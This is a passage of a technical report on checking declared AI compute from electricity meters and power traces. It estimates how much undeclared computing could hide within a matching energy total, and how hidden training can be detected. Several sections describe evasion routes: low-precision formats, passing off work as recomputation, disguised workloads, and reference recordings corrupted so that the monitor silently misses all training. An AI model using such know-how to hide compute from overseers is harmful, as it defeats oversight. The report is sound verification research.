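The A100 experiment did not test the effect of voltage, because the computing platform did not let the researchers set the clock speed and the chip's control software kept it between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz. The paper instead assumes a factor of about 1.5 for voltage, because supply voltages are close to one volt and vary by roughly 10% in either direction, which gives (1.1 / 0.9)² ≈ 1.5. This is a reasonable estimate from device physics, but an operator with full control of the clock might have a wider range.

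In *Pagoda*, Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) varied the clock speed of Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI outside data centers. Energy per operation was lowest at 0.7 gigahertz, a middle setting on a chip that can reach 1.3 gigahertz. A verifier therefore could not assume that the slowest setting uses the least energy per operation.

### When memory sets the pace

Data location made so little difference on the A100 because, in large matrix multiplications, the chip uses each number many times after fetching it from main memory, so the energy spent on fetching is small per operation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* puts the energy of an access to main memory at about a hundred times that of an access to on-chip memory. It predicts that location will matter much more in memory-bound work, where the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Language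 models do a lot of this work when they write an answer, because they generate it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

The Jetson measurements give an idea of the size of the effect. Prashanthi and colleagues estimate that an operation costs 3.86 pJ and that moving one byte to or from memory costs 141 pJ. Leaving out the power that the device draws regardless of its work, this gives

Energy per operation = 3.86 + 141 / I (in pJ)

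where I is the number of operations the program performs for each byte it moves. BERT, an early language model, performs about 30 operations per byte, so the formula gives about 8.5 pJ. A small LSTM, an older type of language model, performs only 0.67 operations per byte, which gives about 215 pJ. The measured costs were higher still, at about 44 and 1,700 pJ, because they include the constant power draw and the programs' inefficiencies.

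Those figures are for one input at a time. When the LSTM processed 64 inputs together, it rose from 0.6 billion to 10.8 billion operations per joule, because each number fetched from memory was used for many inputs. The verifier would have seen the same model, format and device in both cases. The absolute energy per operation on a small Jetson will not carry over to a data center, but the underlying problem should, because the Jetson needs about 89 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units fully supplied with data and an A100 needs about 101.

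*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* also tested a single layer of a real language model, Pythia-6.9B, running mostly in int8 on real text. Each additional operation used 2.54 or 3.21 pJ, depending on the shape of the layer. Measured by the same method, an additional int8 operation on matrices of zeros used 0.53 pJ. Part of the difference comes from operations the layer ran in fp16, and the real text would also have flipped more bits than zeros do. A verifier who applied the figure for zeros to the real layer would have overestimated its operations five- or sixfold.

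### Power and model FLOP utilization

A different approach skips the individual operations and relates power to MFU, the useful share of a chip's peak rate. Enskat and Wiesner tested this for a purpose other than verification. They wanted to predict a chip's power in computer simulations, before anyone runs the job. For this they needed a quantity that software can calculate without access to the chip:

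MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / peak FLOP per second

Training a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, plus a smaller amount that depends on the length of the text. A verifier could calculate the total from a declaration that is detailed enough.

The training runs covered three families of language model, three formats, seven batch sizes (the number of texts the chip processes together) and two text lengths, with four repeats of each combination. They used five Nvidia GPU models and one from AMD. Power rose roughly linearly with MFU on every GPU, but the slope ranged from 1.21 watts per percentage point of MFU on the AMD chip to 4.49 on the A100. Text length made no measurable difference.

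A verifier would have to use the line in reverse, to estimate MFU from power, which magnifies the error. On the A100, a single line for all formats and batch sizes predicted power with an average error of 11%. At a draw of 250 watts, this error is about 27 watts, which corresponds to about 6 percentage points of MFU. The chip's average MFU was only 28% at the largest batch size.

Power is least reliable as a measure of operations at small batch sizes, where training becomes memory-bound. When the batch size increased from 1 to 128, the A100's MFU rose about 70-fold but its power rose only from 189 to 307 watts, so it did roughly 40 times as much useful work per joule. Across the six GPUs, MFU rose by a factor of 36 to 72 and power by a factor of 1.1 to 2.0.

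When Enskat and Wiesner fitted separate lines by format and batch size, they calculated the 1% error on the same data they used to fit the lines, so new jobs may fit less well. They did not study inference, but their results suggest that MFU alone would be a poor guide there, because generating text is memory-bound, as training is at a batch size of 1.

### Operations the model did not strictly need

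Even a perfect count of the operations that the chips executed might not match an honest declaration. In training, a model processes its data from the first layer to the last, producing intermediate results, and then works backwards through these results to adjust its parameters. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and have the chips calculate them again when needed. These repeated calculations use electricity like any other operations, but they count towards HFU and not MFU.

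Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP although its chips executed 1.5 × 10^25, because they did a lot of recomputation. If the chips' HFU was 60%, their MFU was 40%. A verifier who converted the electricity correctly would find 5 × 10^24 undeclared operations, even though the operator had hidden nothing. Scher and Thiergart warn that a dishonest operator could exploit this gap by passing off other work as recomputation.

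Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the ratio of HFU to MFU. A limit of 1 would rule out recomputation, which they say would make training substantially less efficient. A limit of 1.5 would accommodate the run in the example, but an operator that recomputed nothing would then have 5 × 10^24 operations to spare.

Measuring how much recomputation the declared program does would be more precise. Baker and colleagues propose counting declared operations by re-running parts of declared programs with a profiler, a tool that records what a program does on a chip, or with the chip's own performance counters. The same re-run could show how many of those operations are repeats. In any case, the verifier must know whether a declaration gives model operations or executed operations before comparing it with electricity use.

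### What narrows the conversion

The conversion becomes far more accurate once the verifier knows the chip, the format, the workload and the clock. For matrix multiplication on an A100, the measured ranges and the assumed voltage factor of 1.5 imply roughly the following:

| What the verifier knows | Highest possible energy per operation, as a multiple of the lowest |
|---|---|
| Chip | 37 |
| Chip and format (fp16) | 3 |
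| Chip, format and workload | 1.5 |
| Chip, format, workload and clock | 1.03 |

For the last row, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* repeated its measurements on three more A100s of the same model, and the results agreed to within 2–3%, which is encouraging for a verifier who wants to calibrate on its own hardware. The difference is probably larger between chip generations, or between sites with different cooling and firmware, but the paper did not measure it. It also did not use an off-chip meter, which would have included losses in the power supply.

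The verifier can measure the energy use of a declared workload by re-running a sample of it with the original data, which accounts for the effects of both operand values and data location. Within that workload, power can then be converted into operations reliably. When the A100 ran matrix multiplications of different sizes, its power rose almost linearly with the number of operations per second, as long as arithmetic was the bottleneck. However, this relationship differs between workloads, so an average across many workloads could be wrong for all of them.

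The clock is the hardest of the four to establish. If the verifier re-runs the work at a different clock speed from the operator's, the voltages may differ and the result could be off by the full factor of 1.5. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* finds that re-running the work would then barely reduce the amount of undeclared computing that a matching total could conceal, compared with checking the format alone. It names three possible remedies, none of which is ready for use: trustworthy clock readings from the chip, a site-wide rule that fixes the clock, or an antenna beside the rack that picks up the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

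Baker and colleagues suggest inferring the clock speed instead. A verifier could assume that operators get as many operations per second out of their chips as power and temperature limits allow, since idle capacity is expensive. Some operators have good reasons not to do this, such as customers who need quick responses. Outside conditions also matter a little. When Meta trained Llama 3, the rate of work varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

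Even then, the result may be a list of possibilities, which Baker and colleagues call a "menu of options". The same power record could correspond to one number of operations if the chips were training a model in a certain way, and a different number if they were running one. The operator would have to account for its chips by producing the results of one of the options. The verifier therefore has to establish what kind of work the chips did before it can convert the electricity into a number of operations.

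## How much undeclared computing could fit within a matching electricity total?

Even if the declaration matches the electricity total, the operator may have done more computing than it declared, because the verifier knows only roughly how much energy the declared work needed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a preprint from October 2026 revised in November, Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham calculate how large the undeclared part could be before the total looked wrong, which they call β. Because β reflects the verifier's uncertainty, a high value is not evidence that an operator has hidden anything.

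Electricity and machine time both limit undeclared computing. The electricity it uses has to fit within the verifier's uncertainty about energy use, and the machine time it takes has to fit within what the declared work leaves free.

### The energy limit

The energy on the meter covers the declared work, any undeclared work, and the overhead, which is whatever the chip draws regardless of what it computes. The verifier knows how many operations the operator declared, but it knows the energy cost of each one only within a range, and the same is true of the overhead. An honest operator could have been at the expensive end of both ranges, so the verifier has to accept any total up to that level. If the work was in fact at the cheap end of both, the difference could have powered other operations:

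Undeclared operations ≤ (declared operations × width of declared cost range + width of overhead range) / least cost of an extra operation

Kimpson and colleagues applied this formula using measurements from A100s. For the energy per operation of the declared computing, they used 1.10 to 2.19 pJ, the range for fp16 matrix multiplication. This assumes the verifier has already confirmed the number format. If the format were unknown, the range would be 17 times as wide.

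The overhead range is 59.8 to 101.0 watts, a width of 41.2 watts. It runs from the lowest to the highest of 25 idle readings, widened by 5% at each end for meter error.

### What one more operation costs

A separate experiment measured the least energy an extra operation could use. Each measurement lasted ten seconds and began with the same burst of fp16 work, which kept the chip busy for 30% of the time. The chip then performed extra matrix multiplications, from none to enough to fill another 48% of the time, and sat idle for the rest. Since only the number of extra multiplications changed, the slope of energy against extra operations gives the energy used by one more operation.

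The slope was 0.53 pJ for int8 and 0.77 pJ for fp16, and the points lay almost exactly on a straight line (R² above 0.999). To be cautious, Kimpson and colleagues used the lower ends of the confidence intervals, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ, because a lower value gives a larger β.

Dividing total energy by total operations would have given figures 0.26 to 0.39 pJ higher, because that method also counts energy the chip would have used anyway. This is why multiplying int8 zeros took 0.786 pJ in the earlier tests and only 0.53 pJ here. An undeclared operation raises the meter reading only by the extra energy it uses, so the lower figure is the right one for this purpose.

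The extra matrices contained only zeros, which take the least energy to multiply, but 0.51 pJ is still far more than the arithmetic itself needs. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) lists 0.07 pJ for multiplying two 8-bit integers on a 7-nanometer chip, the A100's generation. The A100 figure counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so the pair uses about 15 times as much energy as the multiplication alone. Most of the difference presumably goes into moving numbers around the chip, and later designs could reduce it. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) assumes 0.52 pJ per 16-bit operation for the H100, about a third less than the A100's 0.77 pJ, but this figure is an input to its energy estimates and is for ordinary data instead of zeros.

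### The time limit

The paper defines a machine's capacity as the number of operations it could perform in the declared format if it ran at its published peak speed for the whole period. Utilization, h, is the share of this capacity that the declared operations use. It counts executed operations, including any recomputation.

Declared work that takes up a share h of the capacity leaves at most 1 − h of the time free. Undeclared work may use a faster format. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second in fp16 and 624 trillion in int8, a ratio (γ) of 2, so the free time has room for up to γ × (1 − h) of the machine's capacity. β is the smaller of the two limits:

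β(h) = min [ s × h + b, γ × (1 − h) ]

Here s is the width of the declared energy-use range divided by the minimum energy use, and b is the width of the overhead range divided by the power that extra operations would draw at the declared format's peak speed.

The energy limit rises with utilization, because more declared work means more energy the verifier is unsure about. The time limit falls, because a busier machine has less room. β is therefore fairly small on a nearly idle machine, largest where the two lines cross, and zero at full utilization. The peak is at

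h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ), where β* = γ × (s + b) / (s + γ)

The operator decides how heavily to use its machines, so a verifier that wants a guarantee has to quote the peak.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a developer could prove it had not done a large training run by showing that the FLOP of its verified workloads add up to the total capacity of its data centers. This relies on the time limit being zero at full utilization. In practice, the totals will not match if capacity means published peak speed. A machine that trained all month at 50% of its peak would still have a time limit of 1, equal to its entire fp16 capacity. Baker and colleagues ask only that declared uses account for a "sufficiently high fraction" of the total, and β indicates how large the rest could be.

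### The result for an A100

With the measured values, the calculation is short:

- s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14
- b = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) = 41.2 / 159 = 0.26
- h* = (2 − 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 0.42
- β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 1.16

An A100 can perform 1.12 × 10^18 fp16 operations in one hour. At 42% utilization, the operator declares 4.7 × 10^17. The energy used by those operations is uncertain by 0.143 kilowatt-hours, and the overhead by 0.041. The combined 0.184 kilowatt-hours could power 1.3 × 10^18 int8 operations, which is also how many the A100 could perform in the remaining 58% of the hour.

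A value above one means that the number of undeclared operations could exceed the maximum number the machine could have performed in the declared format. This is possible because int8 operations run twice as fast as fp16 ones.

Above 42% utilization, the meter reading does not tighten the limit on undeclared computing. The true threshold is probably somewhat lower, since the energy attributed to the declared work already includes some idle power. At 60%, for instance, the energy limit is 1.54 and the time limit is only 0.80, so the verifier could calculate the tighter limit from the published peak speeds and the declaration alone. Even at 42%, the verifier would have to accept an average draw of up to about 390 watts per chip. Chowdhury and colleagues put an A100 at full load at 300 to 400 watts, so nearly any reading would pass.

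If all work uses fp16, γ falls to 1 and the minimum energy rises to 0.76 pJ. β then peaks at 0.66, at 34% utilization. This peak is more relevant to a rule about training large models, because Kimpson and colleagues do not consider int8 viable for that. The largest undeclared amount they demonstrated on a real chip was 0.41, at 22% utilization, where the formula gives 0.72. For a verifier who has a meter and has confirmed the number format, the true maximum on this hardware is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, if the measured ranges are wide enough.

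Away from the peak, β can be much smaller. The operator in the opening example declared 6 million busy hours out of 7.2 million. Its utilization was therefore 33% if its chips averaged 40% of their peak speed while busy, or 8% if they averaged 10%. If the chips were A100s, β would be 0.97 in the first case and 0.44 in the second.

To compare this with a legal threshold, suppose the same β applied to each of 10,000 A100s. Together they can perform about 8.1 × 10^24 fp16 operations in a 30-day month. A β of 1.16 would leave room for 9.4 × 10^24 undeclared operations a month, which would reach the former US reporting rule's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 11 months. With a β of 0.66, it would take about 19 months.

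### From 1.16 to 0.059

A verifier who knows more can use narrower ranges. Kimpson and colleagues add information and assumptions one at a time, each on top of the last:

| Added information or assumption | What changes | Peak β |
|---|---|---|
| Declared format confirmed | Declared cost is 1.10 to 2.19 pJ | 1.16 |
| Clock speed and data location observed | Not calculated | – |
| Declared work re-run by the verifier | Declared cost known to within 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
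| Undeclared work costs as much as the measured model layers | Least cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| Chip has a program loaded throughout | Overhead width falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work makes the largest absolute difference, because a measured energy value replaces the range from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. Some error remains because the verifier does not use the operator's own chips. Differences between A100s of the same model, 0.02 to 0.04 pJ, would put β at 0.29 to 0.32. Kimpson and colleagues chose an error of 0.05 pJ to allow for slightly more variation. They calculated that an error of 0.2 pJ, which they suggest for chips from different manufacturers, would raise β to about 0.54.

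These figures all assume the verifier knows the operator's clock speed. If it does not, β stays at about 1 even after the re-run. Kimpson's follow-up, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, says the bound "tightens sharply" once the verifier can re-run the declared work, but this will not hold in practice until a verifier can observe the clock.

The step from 0.34 to 0.071 assumes that the operator wants useful results. Multiplying zeros takes little energy but produces nothing of value, so Kimpson and colleagues replaced the energy per operation for int8 zeros with the marginal energy per operation for the Pythia-6.9B layer. They used 2.53 pJ, the lower confidence limit for the less energy-intensive of the two shapes they measured. Each unexplained joule could then supply about a fifth as many operations. They do not claim that all useful computing takes at least this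 much energy, and two shapes of one layer, both mostly in int8, are a small sample.

This assumption does not depend on the re-run. Applying it to the first row of the table gives a β of about 0.40 by the same formula. A verifier willing to make this assumption would therefore gain almost as much as from re-running the work, without having to observe the operator's clock.

The last step excludes the lowest idle readings from the overhead estimate, because they came from cards in a cold state that a card doing declared work cannot be in. This raises the minimum from 62.9 to 73.4 watts before the allowance for meter error. On its own, the change lowers the initial β only from 1.16 to 1.12. It matters more after the other steps, when overhead accounts for 0.040 of the remaining β of 0.059. A trusted on-site measurement of the overhead would cut β to 0.030.

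If the verifier instead assumes that the undeclared work runs in fp16, β falls to 0.66 with the format confirmed and to 0.23 after a re-run. The verifier cannot combine these results with the figure for the model layers, because both replace the same value for minimum energy use.

For the 10,000 A100s, a β of 0.059 would leave room for 4.8 × 10^23 undeclared operations a month, and at that rate it would take more than 17 years to reach 10^26. But a verifier cannot reach a β of 0.059 by inspection alone, because it would need a clock reading that nobody can yet provide and would have to accept an assumption about how much electricity is used by work it never sees.

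### How well the bound holds up

Kimpson and colleagues assume a perfect meter, which is reasonable for the instrument itself. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used an external meter on a server with four H100s, and the meter's accuracy was 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range. The A100 experiments used the chip's own energy counter, for which Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure, and the 5% allowance comes from much older chips. Dropping that allowance would lower β only from 1.16 to 1.13.

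The location of the meter matters more than its precision. An external meter also registers losses in the power supply and perhaps cooling, which widen the overhead range. If a verifier metered the whole site and the site's PUE were uncertain by 0.03, there would be another 9 watts of unexplained power for each chip drawing 300 watts. That would raise β from 1.16 to about 1.19 at the top of the table, and from 0.059 to about 0.070 at the bottom.

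The assumption that the declared work really ran matters much more. If it didn't run, the energy and time set aside for it could go to other work, and undeclared computing could reach the chip's entire int8 capacity, or 2 on the scale of β. A power meter cannot rule this out. Baker and colleagues would re-run samples of the declared work to confirm it, which would support the assumption behind β and also narrow the range of energy the work could have used.

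In some respects the bound is probably too high. It combines the declared work that uses the least energy, the lowest overhead and the extra operations that use the least energy, and no one has shown that a single chip can achieve all three at once. It also assumes published peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach. At the speeds of the researchers' own programs, declared and undeclared work would fit into the period together only up to about 24% utilization, and the highest β in that range is about 0.77. The researchers do not offer 0.77 as a bound because a better program might run faster.

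The untested clock speeds could raise β. If an operator could raise or lower the voltage by 10% by changing the clock speed, and every energy term in the formula scaled with the square of the voltage, β would be about 1.46. The published upper limit of 1.16 applies only to the range of conditions that the researchers measured.

Chips newer than the A100 would need their own measurements, and some of their features point to a higher β. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (2026) cites Nvidia's published peaks for its Rubin generation: 17.5 quadrillion operations per second in an 8-bit floating-point format (FP8) and 4.0 quadrillion in 16-bit formats. That is a ratio of 4.375, compared with 2 on the A100. With this ratio and the A100's other values, β would peak at about 1.61, at 63% utilization. Rubin's other values would differ too,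 so this calculation shows only the effect of the ratio.

Newer chips also offer 4-bit formats. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports that an Nvidia Blackwell chip drew 16.75 watts in 4-bit tests and about 46 watts in FP8. If the 4-bit operations run at least as fast, each uses at most a little over a third as much energy, which raises the limit that energy places on undeclared computing. Whether 4-bit operations would be useful to an operator with something to hide is a separate question, as it is for int8.

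The calculation also covers only one chip. In a data center, thousands of chips share power supplies and cooling, and the operator decides how to divide declared work among them and among several formats. Kimpson and colleagues leave a bound for a whole facility as an open problem, so the figures for 10,000 A100s are only a rough guide.

Finally, β uses only the energy total. If power could vary freely from moment to moment within the measured ranges, a detailed power trace would give no more information than the total about how many operations ran. But a real chip's power can rise only so fast, its control software changes the clock in characteristic ways, and a declared schedule restricts when work can happen. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier who modelled these constraints could get a tighter limit from the trace. They note that patterns in the trace over time may also show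 what kind of work the chips were doing.

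## Do training and inference draw power differently?

When many chips train a model together, their power draw rises and falls in sync, about once a second. Ordinary serving doesn't produce this synchronized pattern. A verifier with a fast enough meter can look for the pattern without knowing how many operations the chips performed. Several studies have tested this method, but those that used real measurements metered individual chips, and the only study of a whole data center used a simulated meter.

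### Why training has a rhythm

In synchronous training, which is typical for the largest models, each accelerator uses its own share of the data to calculate how the model's parameters should change. The accelerators then exchange and combine their results, and none can start the next iteration until the exchange is complete. They draw a lot of power while calculating and less while exchanging data. Because they wait for one another, they all switch between calculating and exchanging at the same time.

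*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* takes its figures for the swing from Ko and Zhu, who modelled training power in 2025 for research on grid stability. An iteration lasts about a second, calculation takes up 55% to 80% of it, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. At the example site, a busy accelerator draws 0.75 kW more than an idle one, so a 30% drop in that difference is 0.225 kW. If all 10,000 accelerators trained one model, the IT load would fall and rise by about 2.25 MW with each iteration.

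*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded this kind of cycle on real hardware. The dataset gives the power of individual GPUs ten times a second during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and 405 runs of serving. Each fine-tuning iteration began with a short burst of high power during the forward pass, in which the model processes its data. The backward pass, which works out the changes to the parameters, took longer and its power was more uneven. Power dipped most when the program stopped to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model so far, and fell almost to the level of a GPU that has a program loaded but nothing to do. These dips were regular because the runs normally saved a checkpoint every four iterations, but a long commercial run may save much less often.

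Total power draw also depends on how the developer divides the job among GPUs. When each of four GPUs held a full copy of the model, their power traces lined up closely. When the model's layers were spread across the GPUs, the peaks came one after another, but the total still rose and fell once per iteration.

Inference has two phases. The server first processes the whole prompt at once, in a short burst of high power. It then generates the answer token by token, a memory-bound phase that lasts longer and draws less power. A server handles many requests together and starts new ones as others finish, so the phases of different requests overlap.

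To test how traffic affects power draw, Wang and colleagues replayed two recorded stretches of requests to the same model, each on a pair of H200 GPUs. During the steady stretch, both GPUs stayed near their power limit, with a few brief dips. During the bursty stretch, the pair's combined draw switched repeatedly between about 280 and 1,100 watts. Since both stretches were ordinary serving, a verifier can learn little about the type of work from the power level alone.

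### Sensors at the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 and read it about 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 510 were of training and 170 of inference, using 17 models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The other 250 were of non-AI work, such as sorting numbers, and of the idle chip.

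The classifier first decides whether the chip is doing AI work, and then whether that work is training or inference. It uses the shape of the current and ignores its size, so it cannot rely on one kind of work drawing more power. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen before, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

The main sign of training was the optimizer update, the step at the end of an iteration when the chip changes the model's parameters. During this step the chip mostly moves data to and from memory, so its current dips briefly. Inference has no equivalent step. The dip is a different signal from the one-second power swing of a large cluster, which hardly exists on a single chip because it has no other chips to wait for. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports that on one A100, the power variation that repeated with each iteration was only a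 few watts out of about 370.

A much slower sensor would have worked almost as well. Nearly all of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256.

The experiment's main weakness is that its inference consisted only of reading prompts. In one way this made inference harder to distinguish from training, because training includes the same forward pass and the batches were the same size. But a real server also generates answers, which the experiment did not include. The classifier's error rate on unfamiliar work can also be high. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports that when Kimpson tried two published versions of the classifier on his own recordings of prompt reading, one mistook 2.4% of the five-second windows for training and the other mistook all of them.

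Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, covered far more hardware, with nine GPU types from a laptop chip to the B200. Their classifier used nine readings that Nvidia's software provides once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Over 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, it correctly identified whether a GPU was training 98.2% of the time. On GPU types left out of its training data, its accuracy was above 99% for undisguised workloads. A verifier might therefore not need examples from every type of chip it monitors.

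One reading a second is too slow to follow a one-second rhythm. The classifier can work without that rhythm because its inputs also include how full the memory is, how busy the chip is and how both change over time. A power meter supplies only one of the nine signals, so the 98.2% figure does not apply to a verifier who has only power readings.

Rahman and Tajdari also say their result holds only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering, signs them on their way to the verifier and confirms that the monitoring software is genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp's off-chip probe avoids these requirements, but someone has to install and guard a probe at every chip the verifier wants to monitor.

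Rahman and Tajdari's classifier raised a false alarm on 3.1% of half-minute windows without training. If the same rate applied to 10,000 accelerators that were all running inference, the classifier would wrongly flag about 300 of them in each window. The verifier would have to combine evidence from many chips or many windows before questioning the operator.

### Comparing a chip with a recording of its declared work

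A verifier who has a declaration can run a narrower test by recording the current of the operator's own chip during the declared work and later checking whether it still looks the same. Scher and Thiergart proposed this, and Kimpson tested it in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. A statistical model trained only on recordings of permitted work flags any five-second window that looks different, and three flagged windows out of five consecutive ones trigger an alarm.

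Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 running a small model with 168 million parameters. The declared activities were generating tokens, reading prompts and sitting idle. On the test day, the recordings also contained 188 complete episodes of hidden training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them. The median detection delay was 3.0 seconds across 141 episodes; the other 47 were excluded because they began while the monitor was already in alarm.

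The monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. All but 28 minutes of that time was idle, and the false alarm came during an idle period. Twenty-eight minutes of serving is too little to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour. Even at one false alarm per 8.8 hours, a verifier monitoring 10,000 chips this way would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

An alarm means only that the work differed from the recordings. The monitor was in alarm almost the whole time when the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation.

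The method depends on its reference, the set of recordings that define the declared work. If the reference is incomplete, the monitor may fail in a way the verifier notices. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the monitor flagged all prompt reading. When the reference contained only token generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time.

Other mistakes in the reference can disable the monitor without any visible sign. One part of the reference is used to fit the model of declared work, and the other sets the alarm threshold. When only the second part included idle time, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and it raised no alarms during declared work either. AI training in either part can have the same effect, so the verifier must ensure that the operator cannot train during the recording.

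One safeguard is to run known training occasionally and check that the monitor flags it. This check exposed the faulty threshold, because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of the known training. It does not expose every fault, because some hidden work looks more like the declared work than openly run training does.

The reference should also cover several days. In a side experiment, checking against a reference recorded during four minutes of token generation flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A company that serves many models under changing traffic would need a far larger reference than Kimpson's, and he did not test how much recording that would take.

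### Following the rhythm at the facility meter

A meter on the whole building should register the power swings of thousands of chips working in step, though it cannot pick out one chip's optimizer update. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In their data center, one large job uses 90% of the peak AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The operator declares the large job as inference, and the verifier must decide from five minutes of readings whether it is inference or undeclared training.

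If every iteration took exactly one second, a spectrum, which shows how much the power varies at each frequency, would have an easily detected sharp line at one hertz (Hz), or one cycle per second. Real iterations vary in length because each one waits for the slowest chip, and an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the whole job by tens of percent for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours. The line's frequency changes with the iteration time, and over five minutes the line spreads across so many frequencies that a search for a sharp line fails.

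Kimpson, Baker and Graham follow the line with a method from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves. They cut the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measure each frame at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. For every frequency they calculate L, the logarithm of its strength relative to the median of that frame. The program then looks for the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that has the highest score:

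Score = (sum of L along the path − number of frequency steps moved) / number of frames

Neighbouring frequencies are 0.0625 Hz apart, and each step the path takes between them subtracts one point. A strong line adds more points than that, so the path can follow it as its frequency changes. Inference also has random peaks, but they appear at different frequencies from frame to frame, and jumping between them subtracts more points than it adds. The alarm threshold is the score exceeded by only 1% of the simulated windows without the large training job. In the paper's example, the inference trace scores 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

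At this 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every undisguised training run when the line was steady or wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of them when it wandered by 1.5 Hz, the most tested. A standard search for a fixed line detected 98% of runs when the line was steady but only 23% when it wandered by 0.4 Hz. The tracker's detection rate was always within 4 percentage points of the best that any test could achieve on the same simulated data.

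A 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 five-minute windows. To monitor for longer than one window, Kimpson, Baker and Graham rank each window's score against the scores of 5,000 windows of declared work and convert the rank into a factor. They multiply the factors through the day and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 contributes a factor of about 35, so two in a row are enough to raise an alarm in ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without the large training job, this test raised three false alarms.

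Some disguised workloads are harder to detect. In the hardest unfamiliar cases, the detection rate at the chip fell to between 43% and 88%. At the simulated facility meter, detection fell to 27% of five-minute windows, but longer observation still caught 87% of runs within a day.

All of the facility results come from simulated data, and the training half of the simulation is better supported than the inference half. The training half is based on published measurements, although Ko and Zhu could compare their model with real facilities only in general terms because detailed facility measurements are proprietary. Kimpson, Baker and Graham built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against measured traces. They deliberately made it noisy, so it varies more than training at the frequencies the tracker searches. Even so, the false-alarm rate is reliable only if real serving resembles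 their model. At a real site, the verifier could set the threshold from recordings it knows contain no training, but it would again need a trustworthy reference.

Other loads can also have a regular cycle. On an A100, the chip's power control produced a line in the power spectrum at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. Servers that only read prompts might also produce a line, and so might bulk model evaluations, a form of research inference. Astronomers who search for gravitational waves keep a list of lines that their instruments produce and discard candidates that match it. A verifier could keep a similar list for each site. A permitted fine-tuning job is harder to handle because its line does come from training, and the meter does not show which job produced it.

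### How fast the meter must be

The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each reading over no more than half a second. This is much faster than a utility's billing meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham varied the two settings separately:

| Meter | Training runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings a second, no averaging | close to 100% |
| 1 reading a second, no averaging | 33% |
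| 1 reading every two seconds, no averaging | no better than chance |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |

A meter normally needs at least two readings per cycle to show a rhythm. The simulated training had up to 1.5 cycles a second, which would normally require at least three readings a second. Two readings a second still worked because a rhythm too fast for the meter appears in its readings as a slower one, which the tracker finds instead. Some meters filter out fast signals before this can happen, and they would need to take about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

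The effect of averaging follows from a simple formula:

Share of the swing that remains = |sin(π × f × τ) / (π × f × τ)|

f is the frequency of the rhythm in hertz, and τ is the averaging time in seconds. With a 1 Hz rhythm, averaging over half a second leaves 64% of the swing. Averaging over a full second leaves none, because each reading covers exactly one high and one low, which cancel out.

In a search for training, a meter's speed matters much more than its precision. In the simulation, the workloads' variation had thousands of times more spectral power than the meter's own noise. A constant error in cooling overhead or idle draw would not matter either, because it adds nothing to the rhythm. The errors that dominate a comparison of energy totals therefore mostly do not affect the search.

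### Batteries and power smoothing

Operators have their own reasons to smooth out these power swings, because swings of several megawatts a second strain the data center's electrical equipment and the grid. Wang and colleagues cite industry work on damping them with software, hardware and energy storage. A battery or similar device can supply power while the chips calculate and recharge while they exchange data. A meter on the grid side of the device would then record a nearly flat load, even though the operator wasn't trying to hide anything.

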